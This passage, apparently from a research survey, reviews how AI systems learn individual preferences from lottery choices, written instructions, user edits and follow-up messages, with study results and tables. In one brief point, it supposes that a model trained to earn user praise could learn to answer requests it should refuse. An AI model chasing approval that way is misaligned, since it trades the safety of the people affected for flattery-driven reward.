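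For now, random sampling seems a sensible default when machine labels are cheap and the model keeps writing new responses. When people have to label a fixed, repetitive collection, the evidence better supports selecting comparisons for both uncertainty and variety.

### One user's preferences

All these methods learn what a population tends to prefer. Melo and colleagues note that human labellers typically agree on only 60–75% of such comparisons. A single reward model treats the disagreement as noise, although some of it probably reflects real differences in taste.

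Which comparisons are worth labelling depends on whether the model is meant to predict the preferences of a population or of one person. Suppose half of all readers strongly prefer short news summaries and half strongly prefer long ones. A trained population model would predict a 0.5 probability that a reader prefers the short summary, and more labels from random readers wouldn't change that prediction. But if an app is meant to personalise summaries for a particular reader, one choice by that reader between a short and a long summary would show which half they probably belong to.

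No single person will label 10,000 pairs, so a personal model has to learn from other people's choices as well. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) tests how far this can go with a simulated tutoring chatbot. The chatbot can answer in six styles, such as a rigorous proof, a worked example or a series of guiding questions. Each student asks 24 questions and chooses between two answers in different styles for each one, so a student makes only 24 comparisons.

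CODuel starts with no preference data. After each student finishes, it updates a shared model of how preferences vary across students. This model provides a starting estimate of the next student's preferences, which CODuel adjusts after every choice. CODuel switches to the shared model only once it has predicted earlier students' choices better than a model that learns about each student separately.

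Puech and colleagues measure regret, which adds up how far both displayed answers fall short of the student's favourite. Suppose the best answer is worth 0.9 to a student, the second best 0.8 and another 0.5. Showing the last two gives a regret of 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. The lowest possible regret is 0.1, because the system has to show two different styles, so the excess regret is 0.4.

CODuel reduced excess regret by 44–48% compared with showing random pairs of styles, across three groups of new students with new topics. A version without sharing reduced it by 27–30%. These totals include the earliest students, for whom there was little or nothing to share. Among the last quarter of students to arrive, CODuel's excess regret was 27–31% lower than the version without sharing. Each student makes only 24 choices, but 350 students together provide 8,400 comparisons.

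Sharing can also make results worse if it assumes that all students are similar. In the group based on eight new hand-written student profiles, two methods that pulled students towards an average removed only 23% of the excess regret, compared with 30% without sharing. CODuel did better because it also learned how much students differ.

The choice of comparisons made little difference. CODuel sometimes shows a less promising pair because the student's choice between them should improve later answers. On the students used for development, this reduced excess regret by only 0.5% compared with always showing the two styles that looked best, which wasn't statistically significant. Bose and colleagues found something similar with CAPE, where learning how preferences go together mattered more than choosing the questions carefully.

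The students were language models with written profiles and preferences that stayed fixed throughout the session. Two of the researchers also judged 204 comparisons on the students' behalf. The simulated choices matched one researcher's 74% of the time and the other's 73%, while the two researchers agreed with each other 69.6% of the time. This is evidence that the simulated choices fit the profiles, but it doesn't show how carefully real students would choose by the last of their 48 answers.

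## Written instructions against recorded choices as guides for an AI agent

An AI agent that acts for one person may have no other users' choices to learn from, only that person's written instructions or a short record of their past choices. Ellis and Huang collected both from the same people and tested whether an agent predicted their later choices better from the instructions or from the record.

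The April 2026 version of their preregistered study covers 147 US adults recruited through the online platform Prolific in February and March that year.

### Choices between lotteries

Participants first chose between two lotteries in each of 13 pairs. Each lottery was a list of possible payments with their probabilities, and the screen also showed summary figures such as the average and highest payment. There were three kinds of pairs.

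| Kind | Pairs | Example: option A | Example: option B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | 60% chance of $3, 40% chance of $1 | 70% chance of $4, 30% chance of $2 |
| Hard | 5 | 25% chance of $3.85, 75% chance of $1.90 | 50% chance of $4.70, 50% chance of $0.80 |
| Behavioural | 6 | $3 for certain | 80% chance of $4 |

The behavioural pairs test expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk. It holds that a person assigns a value, or utility, to each payment, weights it by its probability, and picks the lottery with the higher total. Someone who prefers a certain $3 to an 80% chance of $4 should also prefer a 25% chance of $3 to a 20% chance of $4, because the second pair only divides both chances of winning by four. Many people instead switch to the $4 lottery in the second pair. The other behavioural pairs test for a similar reversal when two lotteries share part of their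 payments.

After the 13 choices, participants wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. They could look back at their choices while writing, saw no example prompts, and had to spend at least a minute on the page. They then decided whether to give an agent their instructions or their record of choices. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves, which served as the test.

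Participants received $5 for finishing, plus a bonus. To set the bonus, the researchers drew one of four sets of answers to the new pairs: the participant's own, those of an agent given the instructions, those of an agent given the choices, and those of an agent given whichever of the two the participant had handed over. They then played out one lottery from that set for real money, which gave participants a financial reason to choose carefully and write useful instructions. Participants earned just over $11 on average for about half an hour.

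### How the agents used the record

Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's strongest models at the time. The prompt agent received the participant's instructions word for word. The choice agent received the participant's 13 earlier choices, each with a full description of both lotteries and the participant's pick. It could reason about these choices before answering, and had to infer the participant's preferences and choose accordingly.

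This is a simple way to use choices, and it requires no training or statistical model. It works partly because the record includes the options people turned down, which many click logs omit.

Ellis and Huang say that using recorded choices successfully depends on careful implementation. People may not give an agent their choices even when these would serve them better than written instructions, and an agent given both may predict less accurately than one given choices alone.

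### Which agent predicted better

Each agent's match rate is the share of the 13 new choices that it predicted correctly. The average was 75% for the choice agent and 71% for the prompt agent, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference between the agents is statistically significant but small, about half a choice in 13. Individual match rates ranged from 31% to 100%, and people who were hard for one agent to predict tended to be hard for the other.

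The choice agent did better on all three kinds of lottery, but its lead was significant only on the easy and behavioural pairs, not on the hard ones. The gap on easy pairs is surprising because sensible instructions should be enough there. It is possibly because simple rules can fail badly on these pairs. In one easy test pair, option A paid either $15 or $11.50 with equal chances, while option B paid $15.50 a quarter of the time and $2.50 otherwise. An agent told to go for the largest prize would choose B, which pays $7.50 less on average.

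For comparison, Ellis and Huang fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's first 13 choices, using each lottery's expected utility as its value. The model describes each person with only two numbers, one for how strongly they dislike risk and one for how consistently they pick the better option. Its match rate was 76%, statistically indistinguishable from Claude's 75%.

The fitted model also suggests why no method did much better. For the median participant, it gave one option a probability above 75% on only eight of the 13 pairs. On the other five, even an agent with a perfect description of the person's tastes would often get the person's choice wrong. This limits how much any agent could gain, so a gap of four points is a larger share of the possible gain than it first appears.

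#### Who benefits from the record

About a quarter of the participants showed none of the reversals that the behavioural pairs test for, and the two agents did about equally well for them. After adjustment for age, test scores and other traits, each additional reversal was associated with a match rate 4.4 points lower for the prompt agent and 2.2 points lower for the choice agent. This implies a gap of nearly ten points between the agents for people with all four possible reversals.

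Some of the reversals that Ellis and Huang treat as behavioural biases are probably noise. For a person with typical fitted values for risk aversion and consistency, the model gives a 64% chance of taking the certain $3 over the 80% chance of $4, and a 54% chance of taking the scaled-down version of the $3 option. If the two choices are independent, this person would switch between the pairs about half the time even without any bias. The people with the most reversals may therefore include many who simply chose less consistently.

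### Why the instructions did worse

The instructions might have been poor, or Claude might have failed to use good ones. Ellis and Huang ran two checks to separate these explanations.

First, they had the prompt agent predict the original 13 choices, which participants had been able to see while writing their instructions. It matched only 69% of them. Instructions that fitted a participant's original choices badly also tended to predict the new ones badly.

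Second, they had Claude write the instructions. Claude received a participant's first 13 choices and the same guidance the participant had, and described that person's preferences. A new agent working from this description alone matched 74% of the test choices, significantly more than with the participant's own text and about as many as with the raw record of choices. Written text can therefore convey nearly everything useful in the choices. The main weakness was what people wrote, which may also have been true of some of the email prompts in the GATE study.

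An AI-written description could be useful because a person can read and correct it, which is hard to do with a list of 13 lottery choices. The experiment didn't test whether people's corrections would improve the descriptions or bring the original errors back.

### Picking the wrong agent

Of the 147 participants, 87 (59%) handed over their choices and the other 60 handed over their instructions. Three-quarters of those who handed over choices got an agent that did at least as well as one guided by their instructions, while nearly half of those who handed over instructions would have done better with their choices. Overall, 35% picked the agent that turned out worse.

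This figure probably overstates how badly people judged. The two agents gave different answers on only a quarter of the questions, or about three per person. The choice agent's overall lead of four points implies that it was right on about 58% of those, since 0.25 × (0.58 − 0.42) = 0.04. If that rate held for everyone and each person had exactly three disputed questions, the prompt agent would still come out ahead for about 38% of people by luck.

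Participants' beliefs are better evidence of misjudgement, because they can be averaged over many people. After the test, participants guessed how many of their choices each agent had predicted correctly, and were rewarded for accuracy. Those who had handed over instructions thought, on average, that the prompt agent was ahead by 7.3 percentage points, when it was behind by 4.1. Those who had handed over choices knew which agent was ahead but substantially overestimated its lead, which was 4.5 points.

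Most people (85%) handed over the source they expected to do at least as well as the other. When explaining their decision, 77% mentioned the AI's abilities, but only half mentioned their own ability to communicate. This may partly explain the errors, because the quality of the instructions was the larger problem. The percentages for the explanations are approximate because a language model sorted them.

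So letting users choose between writing instructions and sharing their history won't reliably match each person to the better method. Showing them how each agent would have handled a few of their past decisions might help, though nobody tried that here.

### When instructions and choices conflict

When Ellis and Huang gave Claude both written instructions and recorded choices, it matched 72% of choices, significantly fewer than the 75% matched by the agent given only recorded choices. In principle, an agent with both sources could do better than an agent with either, and at worst it could ignore the instructions and match 75%.

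The loss came from questions where the two single-source agents disagreed. When they agreed, Claude with both sources almost always gave the same answer. When they disagreed, it gave the prompt agent's answer 66% of the time. The prompt agent was right on 42% of these questions and the choice agent on 58%. If Claude picked between them without regard to which was right, its accuracy here would be 0.66 × 0.42 + 0.34 × 0.58, or about 0.47. These questions were about a quarter of the total, so overall accuracy would be about 2.7 points below the choice agent's, close to the observed fall. Claude therefore seems to have had little ability to tell which source to trust on a given question.

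Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices against instructions | Choices ahead by 4 points | Choices ahead by less |
| AI-written description against the person's own | AI-written better | No better |
| Both sources against choices alone | Significantly worse | About the same |
| Sided with instructions in a conflict | 66% | 52% |
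| Sided with choices in a conflict | 34% | 48% |

GPT-5.4's descriptions of people's preferences were worse than Claude's. When GPT-5.4 worked from Claude's descriptions instead, the advantage over people's own instructions returned. This suggests that how well AI-written instructions work depends on which model writes them.

When written instructions conflicted with recorded choices, GPT-5.4 followed the instructions less often than Claude did, but it was only slightly better than chance on those questions. Anthropic trains Claude partly with a set of written principles, and Ellis and Huang suggest this may make Claude follow explicit statements more closely. They didn't test the idea, and the two models differ in many other ways. They call the GPT analysis exploratory because participants knew Claude would make the decisions and may have written with Claude in mind.

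### Whether an agent should copy choices

Scoring an agent by how well it matches later choices favours a method that learns from choices, because copying a person's mistakes raises the score. Participants had a reason to write instructions that avoided their own mistakes, since the agent's decisions could determine their bonus. For example, someone who knows that she takes the certain payment too readily might tell the agent to pick whichever lottery pays more on average. If she then takes the certain payment herself in the test, the prompt agent loses points for following her instructions. The prompt agent was furthest behind for people whose choices reversed most often, which is where one would expect this to happen.

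Ellis and Huang answer part of this objection. They chose lotteries because these lack two familiar causes of a gap between statements and choices, the pull of immediate rewards and the wish to give answers that look good. They say that statements and choices clearly differ where these causes are present, and that this matters for how people should set up agents. They also accept that an agent that puts explicit instructions first may be attractive for safety, but warn of greater misalignment where choices reflect preferences better. That warning assumes that choices are the better guide, which the objection disputes.

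Some results count against the objection. If the instructions were meant to correct mistakes, they should have done well on easy pairs, where a careful person has little to correct, but the prompt agent was significantly behind there. Most participants also handed over their choices, although anyone who wanted an agent to improve on their record had good reason to hand over instructions instead. Neither point is conclusive, because people may have written careless instructions for some pairs and deliberately corrective ones for others.

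The experiment shows that a record of choices predicts what people will do in this setting better than written instructions do. It did not test how often people would want an agent to make the same choices. A more direct test of that would show people the pairs on which the agents disagreed and ask which option they wanted the agent to take.

Whether an agent should follow written instructions or past choices also depends on the job. An agent that makes routine purchases for someone should probably aim to buy what she would have bought. But if she writes that it must never spend more than $200 on a flight, her past $300 flights are a poor reason to ignore that limit. The agent could ask her whenever her instructions and past choices conflict, but in the lottery experiment it would have had to ask about one decision in four.

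### Self-reports about email and chatbots

Lotteries have a few well-defined features, but people make most real decisions with less information about what matters. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) studied a more everyday choice in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*. They showed 50 people pairs of invented email scenarios and asked which reply they would rather have an AI draft. The emails varied in urgency, the effort needed to write them, the sender's importance, and whether they were routine.

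Participants ranked urgency first on average when asked afterwards what had mattered most. But their 750 choices had almost no relationship with urgency and a strong one with effort. The researchers then built simple rules for predicting the choices, each using the same weights for every participant.

| Weights | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| From people's rankings | 57.7% |
| Equal for all four features | 58.9% |
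| From people's choices | 61.3% |

So asking people what mattered worked slightly worse than treating every feature alike. The researchers describe a complete inversion of preferences, but that is too strong, because the average ranks for urgency and effort differed only slightly, at 2.06 and 2.18 out of four. Like the self-reported rankings in the OPEN study, these ranks don't show how much more one feature matters than another. The choices were also hypothetical, since nobody had to send the drafts.

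#### Self-descriptions in PRISM

A larger source of evidence is PRISM, a dataset from late 2023 covering 1,500 people from 75 countries. Participants first described themselves and wrote a few sentences about how they wanted an AI to behave. Then, in each conversation, they wrote a prompt and rated up to four chatbot responses from different models.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a brief check in *Drift*. They gave GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, participants' self-introductions and stated preferences about AI, and had it predict which of two responses each person had preferred. It was right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

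The paper doesn't give the number of people or pairs behind this figure. With 300 independent pairs, for example, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 51% to 63%. The researchers also didn't test GPT-4 Turbo without the self-descriptions, so some or all of its seven points may have come from knowing what people generally like. The score could also be low because people described themselves badly, the model made poor use of good descriptions, or the ratings were too inconsistent to predict. The researchers say the check isn't a comprehensive analysis of stated preferences.

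Their main method, Drift, learns from choices instead. It measures how much more likely a small language model is to write a response when told to be, for example, concise or emotional, and uses a user's past choices to work out how much weight to give each trait. For one PRISM user, 50 examples were enough to predict about 70% of held-out preferences. The researchers tested Drift on only six PRISM users, all with unusually long records, and used a different predictor, so the 13-point lead over self-descriptions is not a fair measure of how much better choices work.

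Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) report a baseline for the whole dataset in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. They trained a model on other participants' ratings, using features of each response such as its length and which chatbot produced it. The model ordered 65.8% of response pairs correctly without any information about the individual. The pairs and predictor differ from those in the GPT-4 Turbo check, but this score is well above 57%, so it is hard to believe that the self-descriptions helped much.

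Participants had also rated how important seven qualities, such as factuality, creativity and safety, were to them. Adding these ratings to the model gave no detectable improvement. Weights learned from each person's ratings in other conversations didn't detectably help either, and lowered accuracy by 0.02 percentage points. Using a better model of what people in general prefer raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

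A record of choices is a good guide only if it contains enough comparable decisions, which limits how far the lottery result extends. An agent can learn a lot about one person from their choices in thirteen lotteries that economists designed to reveal attitudes to risk. But the PRISM participants had a median of six conversations each, on different subjects, and their ratings also depended on what they had asked. Chen and colleagues found that people did differ in lasting ways, such as how much they rewarded longer answers, but weights estimated from one half of a person's conversations barely correlated with those from the other half.

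People who said they cared more about a quality tended to favour responses from chatbots that other participants saw as strong on it. They did not favour responses that scored higher on simple text measures of that quality, such as a count of numbers and names as a measure of factuality. A mismatch between what people say and what they choose can therefore come from how researchers measure the quality.

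More specific statements were more useful for specific features. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. Such comments were the only personal information that improved prediction by an amount distinguishable from zero, and the improvement was just 0.13 percentage points. An instruction like "keep answers under 100 words" is probably more useful to an agent than "be concise and helpful".

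*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 participants two years after the original PRISM study to talk to four models without knowing which was which. They preferred models trained on PRISM ratings to a model given a description of the participant in its prompt. The descriptions contained demographic details and, in some cases, a summary that GPT-4o had written from the participant's statements and past conversations, so the study didn't test instructions people had written themselves. Training on each person's own ratings was only marginally better than training on everyone's together.

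In a survey, the same participants viewed methods that ask for judgements or statements more favourably than methods that infer preferences from demographics, chat history or psychological profiles. The lottery choices were judgements that people gave on request, so most participants' willingness to share those choices with an agent doesn't show that they would be as happy for it to read their old conversations.

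## Learning preferences from users' edits

People often correct an AI system's drafts before using them, and these corrections are a form of implicit feedback. For example, a manager might have an assistant summarise reports and keep turning its paragraphs into short bullet points. A rating of two out of five would show that she was dissatisfied, but not whether the summary was too long, too formal or inaccurate. Her edited version shows what she changed and what she wanted instead. She also has a reason to edit with some care, because she needs the text.

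The edit doesn't show how far the preference extends. She might want bullet points everywhere, or only in notes for herself.

### Inferring a written preference

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes PRELUDE, a framework in which an assistant writes a draft, the user edits it, and the assistant tries to reduce the editing needed in future. The paper measures the amount of editing by edit distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the edited text. Tokens are the words and parts of words that a language model processes.

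Their method, CIPHER, leaves the language model itself unchanged and keeps a store of written preferences. For each new task it does the following:

1. Find the most similar earlier tasks, either one or five, and retrieve the preferences stored with them.
2. Have the language model combine these into one description.
3. Write a draft with that description in the prompt.
4. If the user edits the draft substantially, have the model infer a preference that explains the changes, and store it with the task.
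5. If the user changes little or nothing, store the description that produced the draft.

After the manager's first edit, CIPHER might store "brief bullet points" with that report. It would retrieve that preference for the next report, but ideally not for a letter to a bereaved colleague.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on 200 summaries and 200 emails, with GPT-4 as both the assistant and the simulated user. The user's preferences depended on the document's source, which the assistant wasn't told. For instance, the user wanted Wikipedia pages summarised as brief bullet points and news articles as playful stories for young children. The table shows the total edit distance, averaged over three runs.

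| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference learned early and used for everything | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| Best version of CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| True preference supplied | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by 31% on summaries and 73% on emails. These were strong results for 2024, but the simulated user still edited at least four times as much as when the assistant knew the true preference. Using one preference for all summaries was worse than learning nothing, presumably because a set of notes and a children's story need different formats.

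CIPHER also had some trouble keeping preferences separate. It learned early on to summarise Wikipedia pages in bullet points, but near the end of the test it was also using them for research papers, for which the simulated user wanted something like a tweet.

*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) reports several faults in the test. Some of the hidden preferences, such as "clear", described what a language model does anyway. Edit distance also varied a lot between drafts written from the same preference, and a draft just good enough to leave unedited scored as well as an excellent one.

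They therefore had the simulated user write a separate version of each text. Their method, PROSE, compares its own draft with the user's version, revises the inferred preference and tries again, up to five times. It then discards any preference that the user's other texts don't support. On a scale from 0 (no knowledge of the user's preferences) to 100 (full knowledge), PROSE scored about 73 and CIPHER about 40. But about 21 points of that 33-point gap came from better-worded prompts, since a version that worked like CIPHER but used the new prompts scored about 61.

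Putting the user's earlier texts directly in the prompt scored about 84, so turning them into a description lost some information on average. But the description used about a tenth as many prompt tokens.

### Three ways to train on the same edit

With enough edits, developers can train the model itself. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to do this. Suppose the assistant gives the manager three paragraphs, and she turns only the first into bullet points because she is in a hurry.

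- Supervised training makes the edited text more likely. The model learns to imitate what she ended up with, including the two paragraphs she left alone.
- Preference training treats the edited text as better than the draft and applies a method such as DPO. This pushes the model from paragraphs towards bullet points without assuming that her version was ideal.
- Cost training uses the edit distance as a penalty. A second model learns to predict how much editing a draft will need, and the assistant is trained to write drafts with a low predicted cost.

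Which works best depends on how people edit. Misra and colleagues assume that edits tend to go in the right direction:

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π\*(y′ | x) / π\*(y | x)

Here x is the task, y and y′ are two possible texts, and q is the probability that the user turns one into the other. π\* is the ideal model, which keeps expected editing low without moving too far from the original model. If the ideal model is nine times as likely to write bullet points as paragraphs for some report, the manager must be nine times as likely to turn paragraphs into bullet points as the reverse. Under this assumption, the edits fit the Bradley–Terry model, in which a text has a lower value the more editing it is expected to need, and this justifies using DPO.

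They also assume that the user has at least some probability, γ, of producing the best possible text in a single edit. Editing then shrinks the gap between the assistant's responses and the ideal ones:

gap after editing ≤ (1 − γ) × gap before editing

If the gap is 0.5, a user with a γ of 0.8 reduces it to 0.1 or less, while a user with a γ of 0.1 could leave it as high as 0.45. Supervised training teaches the model to copy the edited texts, so the model can end up with whatever gap remains, and collecting more edits of the same quality doesn't remove it.

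The guarantee for preference training doesn't depend on γ. With enough data, DPO can get arbitrarily close to the ideal even if each edit is only a small improvement. But it may need a great deal of data if the recorded pairs don't cover the kinds of response the trained model might produce.

Cost training needs the original model to produce good drafts at least occasionally, because otherwise there is little evidence of what good drafts cost. The data requirement includes the average squared ratio of a draft's probability under the ideal model to its probability under the original. Suppose there are only two possible drafts, one with bullet points and one without, and the ideal model would use bullet points 90% of the time. If the original uses them half the time, this average is 1.64. If the original uses them only 10% of the time, the average is 8.1, so that part of the requirement is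 about five times as large. Misra and colleagues recommend cost training when the other two methods face large obstacles and the cost follows a simple pattern.

### Combining the methods

Since no method is always best, Misra and colleagues tried combining methods in two ways. Early ensembling trains one model on the supervised and preference objectives together. Late ensembling trains several models separately and chooses between them while the assistant is in use. It favours the model whose drafts have needed the least editing so far, with a bonus for models it has rarely tried.

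They tested these on summary and email tasks adapted from Gao and colleagues. The assistant was the small model Llama 3.1 8B, and a version of Alibaba's Qwen 3 simulated the user. "Strong" users edited for every hidden preference, while "weak" users edited for only some of them each time. The training data contained 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from each kind of user.

The test used 200 new tasks, all with a strong user. Each score is the edit distance divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better. A score above 1 means there were more changes than words in the draft.

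| Training | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervised | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Early ensembling | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Late ensembling | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The results for supervised training fit the theory well. Training nearly halved the editing of summaries when it learned from strong users, but barely helped when it learned from weak ones. With weak users, DPO did better than supervised training on both tasks, although the supervised result for summaries varied a lot between runs.

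DPO's score of 1.08 is harder to explain, because it is worse than no training and came from the users who edited most thoroughly. Misra and colleagues report that DPO and early ensembling tended to produce models that repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. The researchers cut off the repetition before scoring, but a model that repeats itself like this has clearly learned something other than the user's taste.

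Early ensembling was far better than either method alone on summaries, but on emails from weak users it barely improved on no training. Late ensembling was not the best method in any column of the table. Misra and colleagues favour it because it was never far behind. In the table's averages, it trailed the best method by at most 0.08, compared with 0.15 for early ensembling. But when Misra and colleagues average the worst shortfall over runs, the two methods are almost equal, at 0.159 and 0.161. The results support combining the training signals but give little reason to prefer late ensembling to early ensembling.

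Misra and colleagues didn't test cost training because they found it too difficult to implement. Only late ensembling used the amount of editing, which helped it choose between models.

### Faults that users leave alone

All these tests relied mainly on simulated users, who edit differently from real people. Gröner and Chiou (2026) ran a simplified version of PRELUDE with both in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*. GPT-4o, as the simulated user, rewrote drafts thoroughly, and the assistant adapted after a single edit. The 30 human participants often just deleted sentences. Putting their past edits in the prompt produced no significant improvement. A running list of inferred preferences did produce one, but the researchers distrusted this result because everyone in that group seemed to cut text with little or no rephrasing.

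They had also excluded 16 people who left the first summary unchanged, assuming these people weren't taking the task seriously. Developers of a working product can't assume this, since a user may leave a draft unchanged because it is good or because they are busy. CIPHER treats an unchanged draft as good and again stores the preference used to write it, so a wrong guess can be reinforced when a user doesn't bother to correct it.

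Even people who edit AI drafts carefully leave much of the assistant's style in place. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to edit AI drafts of texts such as wedding vows and apology letters until they sounded like their own writing. An automatic measure of style placed the edited texts closer to AI text than to the participants' unaided writing, although participants felt that both represented them equally well. Supervised training on such edits would partly teach a model to reproduce its own style. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people edited AI paragraphs until the text reflected their opinions, and made far fewer and smaller changes than the researchers had expected.

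Misra and colleagues' weak users only partly represent this behaviour. They make a new choice each time about which preferences to enforce, so every preference eventually appears in the data. A real user might always fix the format but never the stiff opening sentence. None of the three training methods could then learn that she dislikes the opening, because she never edits it.

### Corrections that express no taste

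Suppose the manager also changes the date of a meeting from Tuesday to Thursday. That edit corrects a fact, and a system that learned "prefers Thursday" from it would be worse as a result. Participants in Baumler and colleagues' study reported correcting facts in about 31% of documents, even though they had supplied the details for the drafts. Edit distance is a poor guide to how much these corrections matter, because fixing a wrong date may take one substitution while a change to bullet points takes dozens.

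*Learning What to Keep* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to make this distinction in written feedback. The system, SkillGrain, splits feedback into separate rules, predicts whether each will apply to later requests, and stores only those it expects to apply. With simulated feedback and three small models, its average score was 1.1 to 1.6 points above the best alternative. Prompting a model to sort the rules without training didn't reliably help. Edits are probably harder to sort than comments, because the system first has to work out the reason for each change.

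### Showing users what the system inferred

Gao and colleagues point out that an assistant can show a written preference to the user, who can then correct it. In the manager's case, the assistant might display "Use short bullet points in all documents", and she could change "all documents" to "report summaries". Her edits would reveal a preference she might not have thought to write down, and she would then clarify which documents it applies to.

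In *DoubleAgents*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind for organising seminars. It turns users' edits into email templates and written policies, and highlights the policy behind each plan it proposes. When a speaker makes a request that no policy covers, such as presenting by video, the system asks the organiser what to do and saves the answer as a new rule.

Ten people used it over two days with simulated speakers. Their average rating of the effort required fell from 3.2 to 1.9 out of 7, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Two organisers also used it for three real events, approving every action. The study did not compare it with a version that hid its policies, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from better drafts.

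Users can also wrongly correct an inferred preference. Someone who overrates urgency, as participants in Lai and colleagues' email study did, might delete an accurate inference because it didn't match her idea of herself. Asking about a concrete case would probably be safer. Before saving a rule about bullet points, the assistant could show the manager her next email in both formats and ask which one she would send.

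## Learning from follow-up messages, mouse movement and gaze

Users who don't edit a response may still reply to it. If a chatbot makes a chart and the user then asks for a label on the y-axis, the user has shown that the chart was incomplete without being asked to rate it.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied such replies in two public collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. WildChat users got free access to OpenAI's GPT models in return for sharing their conversations, which were mostly about everyday tasks. LMSYS users were on a website that compares chatbots, so many of them were testing the models.

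### Finding feedback in a reply

Liu and colleagues sort feedback into five kinds, of which all but praise count as negative. The examples here are invented.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Praise | "Great, thanks!" |
| Rephrasing the request | "I meant flats, not houses." |
| Pointing out an error | "That's wrong." |
| Correcting an error | "That's wrong, it should return a list." |
| Asking for missing information | "Which of these works on a Mac?" |

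To label large numbers of conversations, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini each whole conversation and some worked examples, and had it label every user message after the first. Compared with the researchers' own hand labels, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged did contain feedback. The training experiments relied on this detector, so their data probably included many messages wrongly labelled as complaints.

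In the hand-labelled conversations, 43 of 74 second messages in LMSYS and 30 of 34 in WildChat contained feedback. Nearly all messages from the fifth onward did. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o classify WildChat messages and found a much lower rate. About 36% of messages after the opening request asked for another attempt and gave feedback, 7% repeated the request without adding anything, 55% made a new request, and under 2% were praise. The rates differ partly because Jin and colleagues count a heavily reworded request as new, while Liu and colleagues count rephrasing as negative feedback.

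Neither count shows how often chatbots disappoint people, because users who have given up don't write again, and satisfied users may not either.

### Poor answers and poor requests

A complaint doesn't prove that the response was bad. If someone asks about houses and then explains that they meant flats, the first response may have been a good answer to a badly worded request.

To check whether poor requests lead to complaints, Liu and colleagues scored requests on seven criteria. In LMSYS, requests that drew complaints averaged 0.231, against 0.311 for random requests. In WildChat the averages were almost equal, at 0.317 and 0.314. Poor requests may therefore explain some complaints in LMSYS, where people are testing chatbots, but there is little sign of this in WildChat, which reflects everyday use. The score is a rough measure because it also rises with complexity and specialist knowledge,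 so a short, clear question can score badly. But the scores for specificity alone show the same pattern.

Refusals weren't the main cause of complaints either. They made up less than 3% of responses and were about as common before a complaint as elsewhere.

Praise can be a worse guide than complaints. In both collections, requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, and some users praised a chatbot for answering something it should have refused. A model trained to earn more praise could learn to answer such requests more often.

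### Training on what users complained about

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of a complaint could improve a model. For requests that had drawn complaints, they had GPT-4o-mini write one set of new answers from the request alone and another from the request, the original response and the complaint. They trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate each set.

GPT-4 scored the trained models on two benchmarks, which use different scales. MTBench has 80 short questions written by people. WildBench has 1,024 longer and harder requests from real users, and the researchers used 500 of them. The table gives averages over five training runs.

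| Conversations and model | MTBench, request only | MTBench, with complaint | WildBench, request only | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.65 | 24.47 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 48.97 | 41.47 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.66 | 31.80 |

Using the complaint improved scores in three of the four MTBench comparisons and worsened them in all four WildBench comparisons. Vicuna scored 26.0 on WildBench before this training and did worse after training on answers that used complaints.

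Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. Targeted fixes may help only with easy tasks. Alternatively, WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, and a model that has learned to infer unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives an example of how the second problem could arise. A user asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. If training pairs a vegan recipe with the original request, the model learns to give vegan recipes to people who didn't ask for them. In the paper's sample of real feedback, a language model classified only 48% as feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The rest could still help personalise responses to the user who gave it.

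But Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that feedback is more useful than Liu and colleagues' results suggest, and that automatic judges fail to detect the improvement. They had two models revise responses from real conversations, with and without the user's feedback. Seeing the feedback raised the share of revisions that resolved the user's complaint from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. When only the revision written with feedback resolved the complaint, a stronger Gemini model picked it as the better one in just 34% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash's revisions and 54% for Qwen's.

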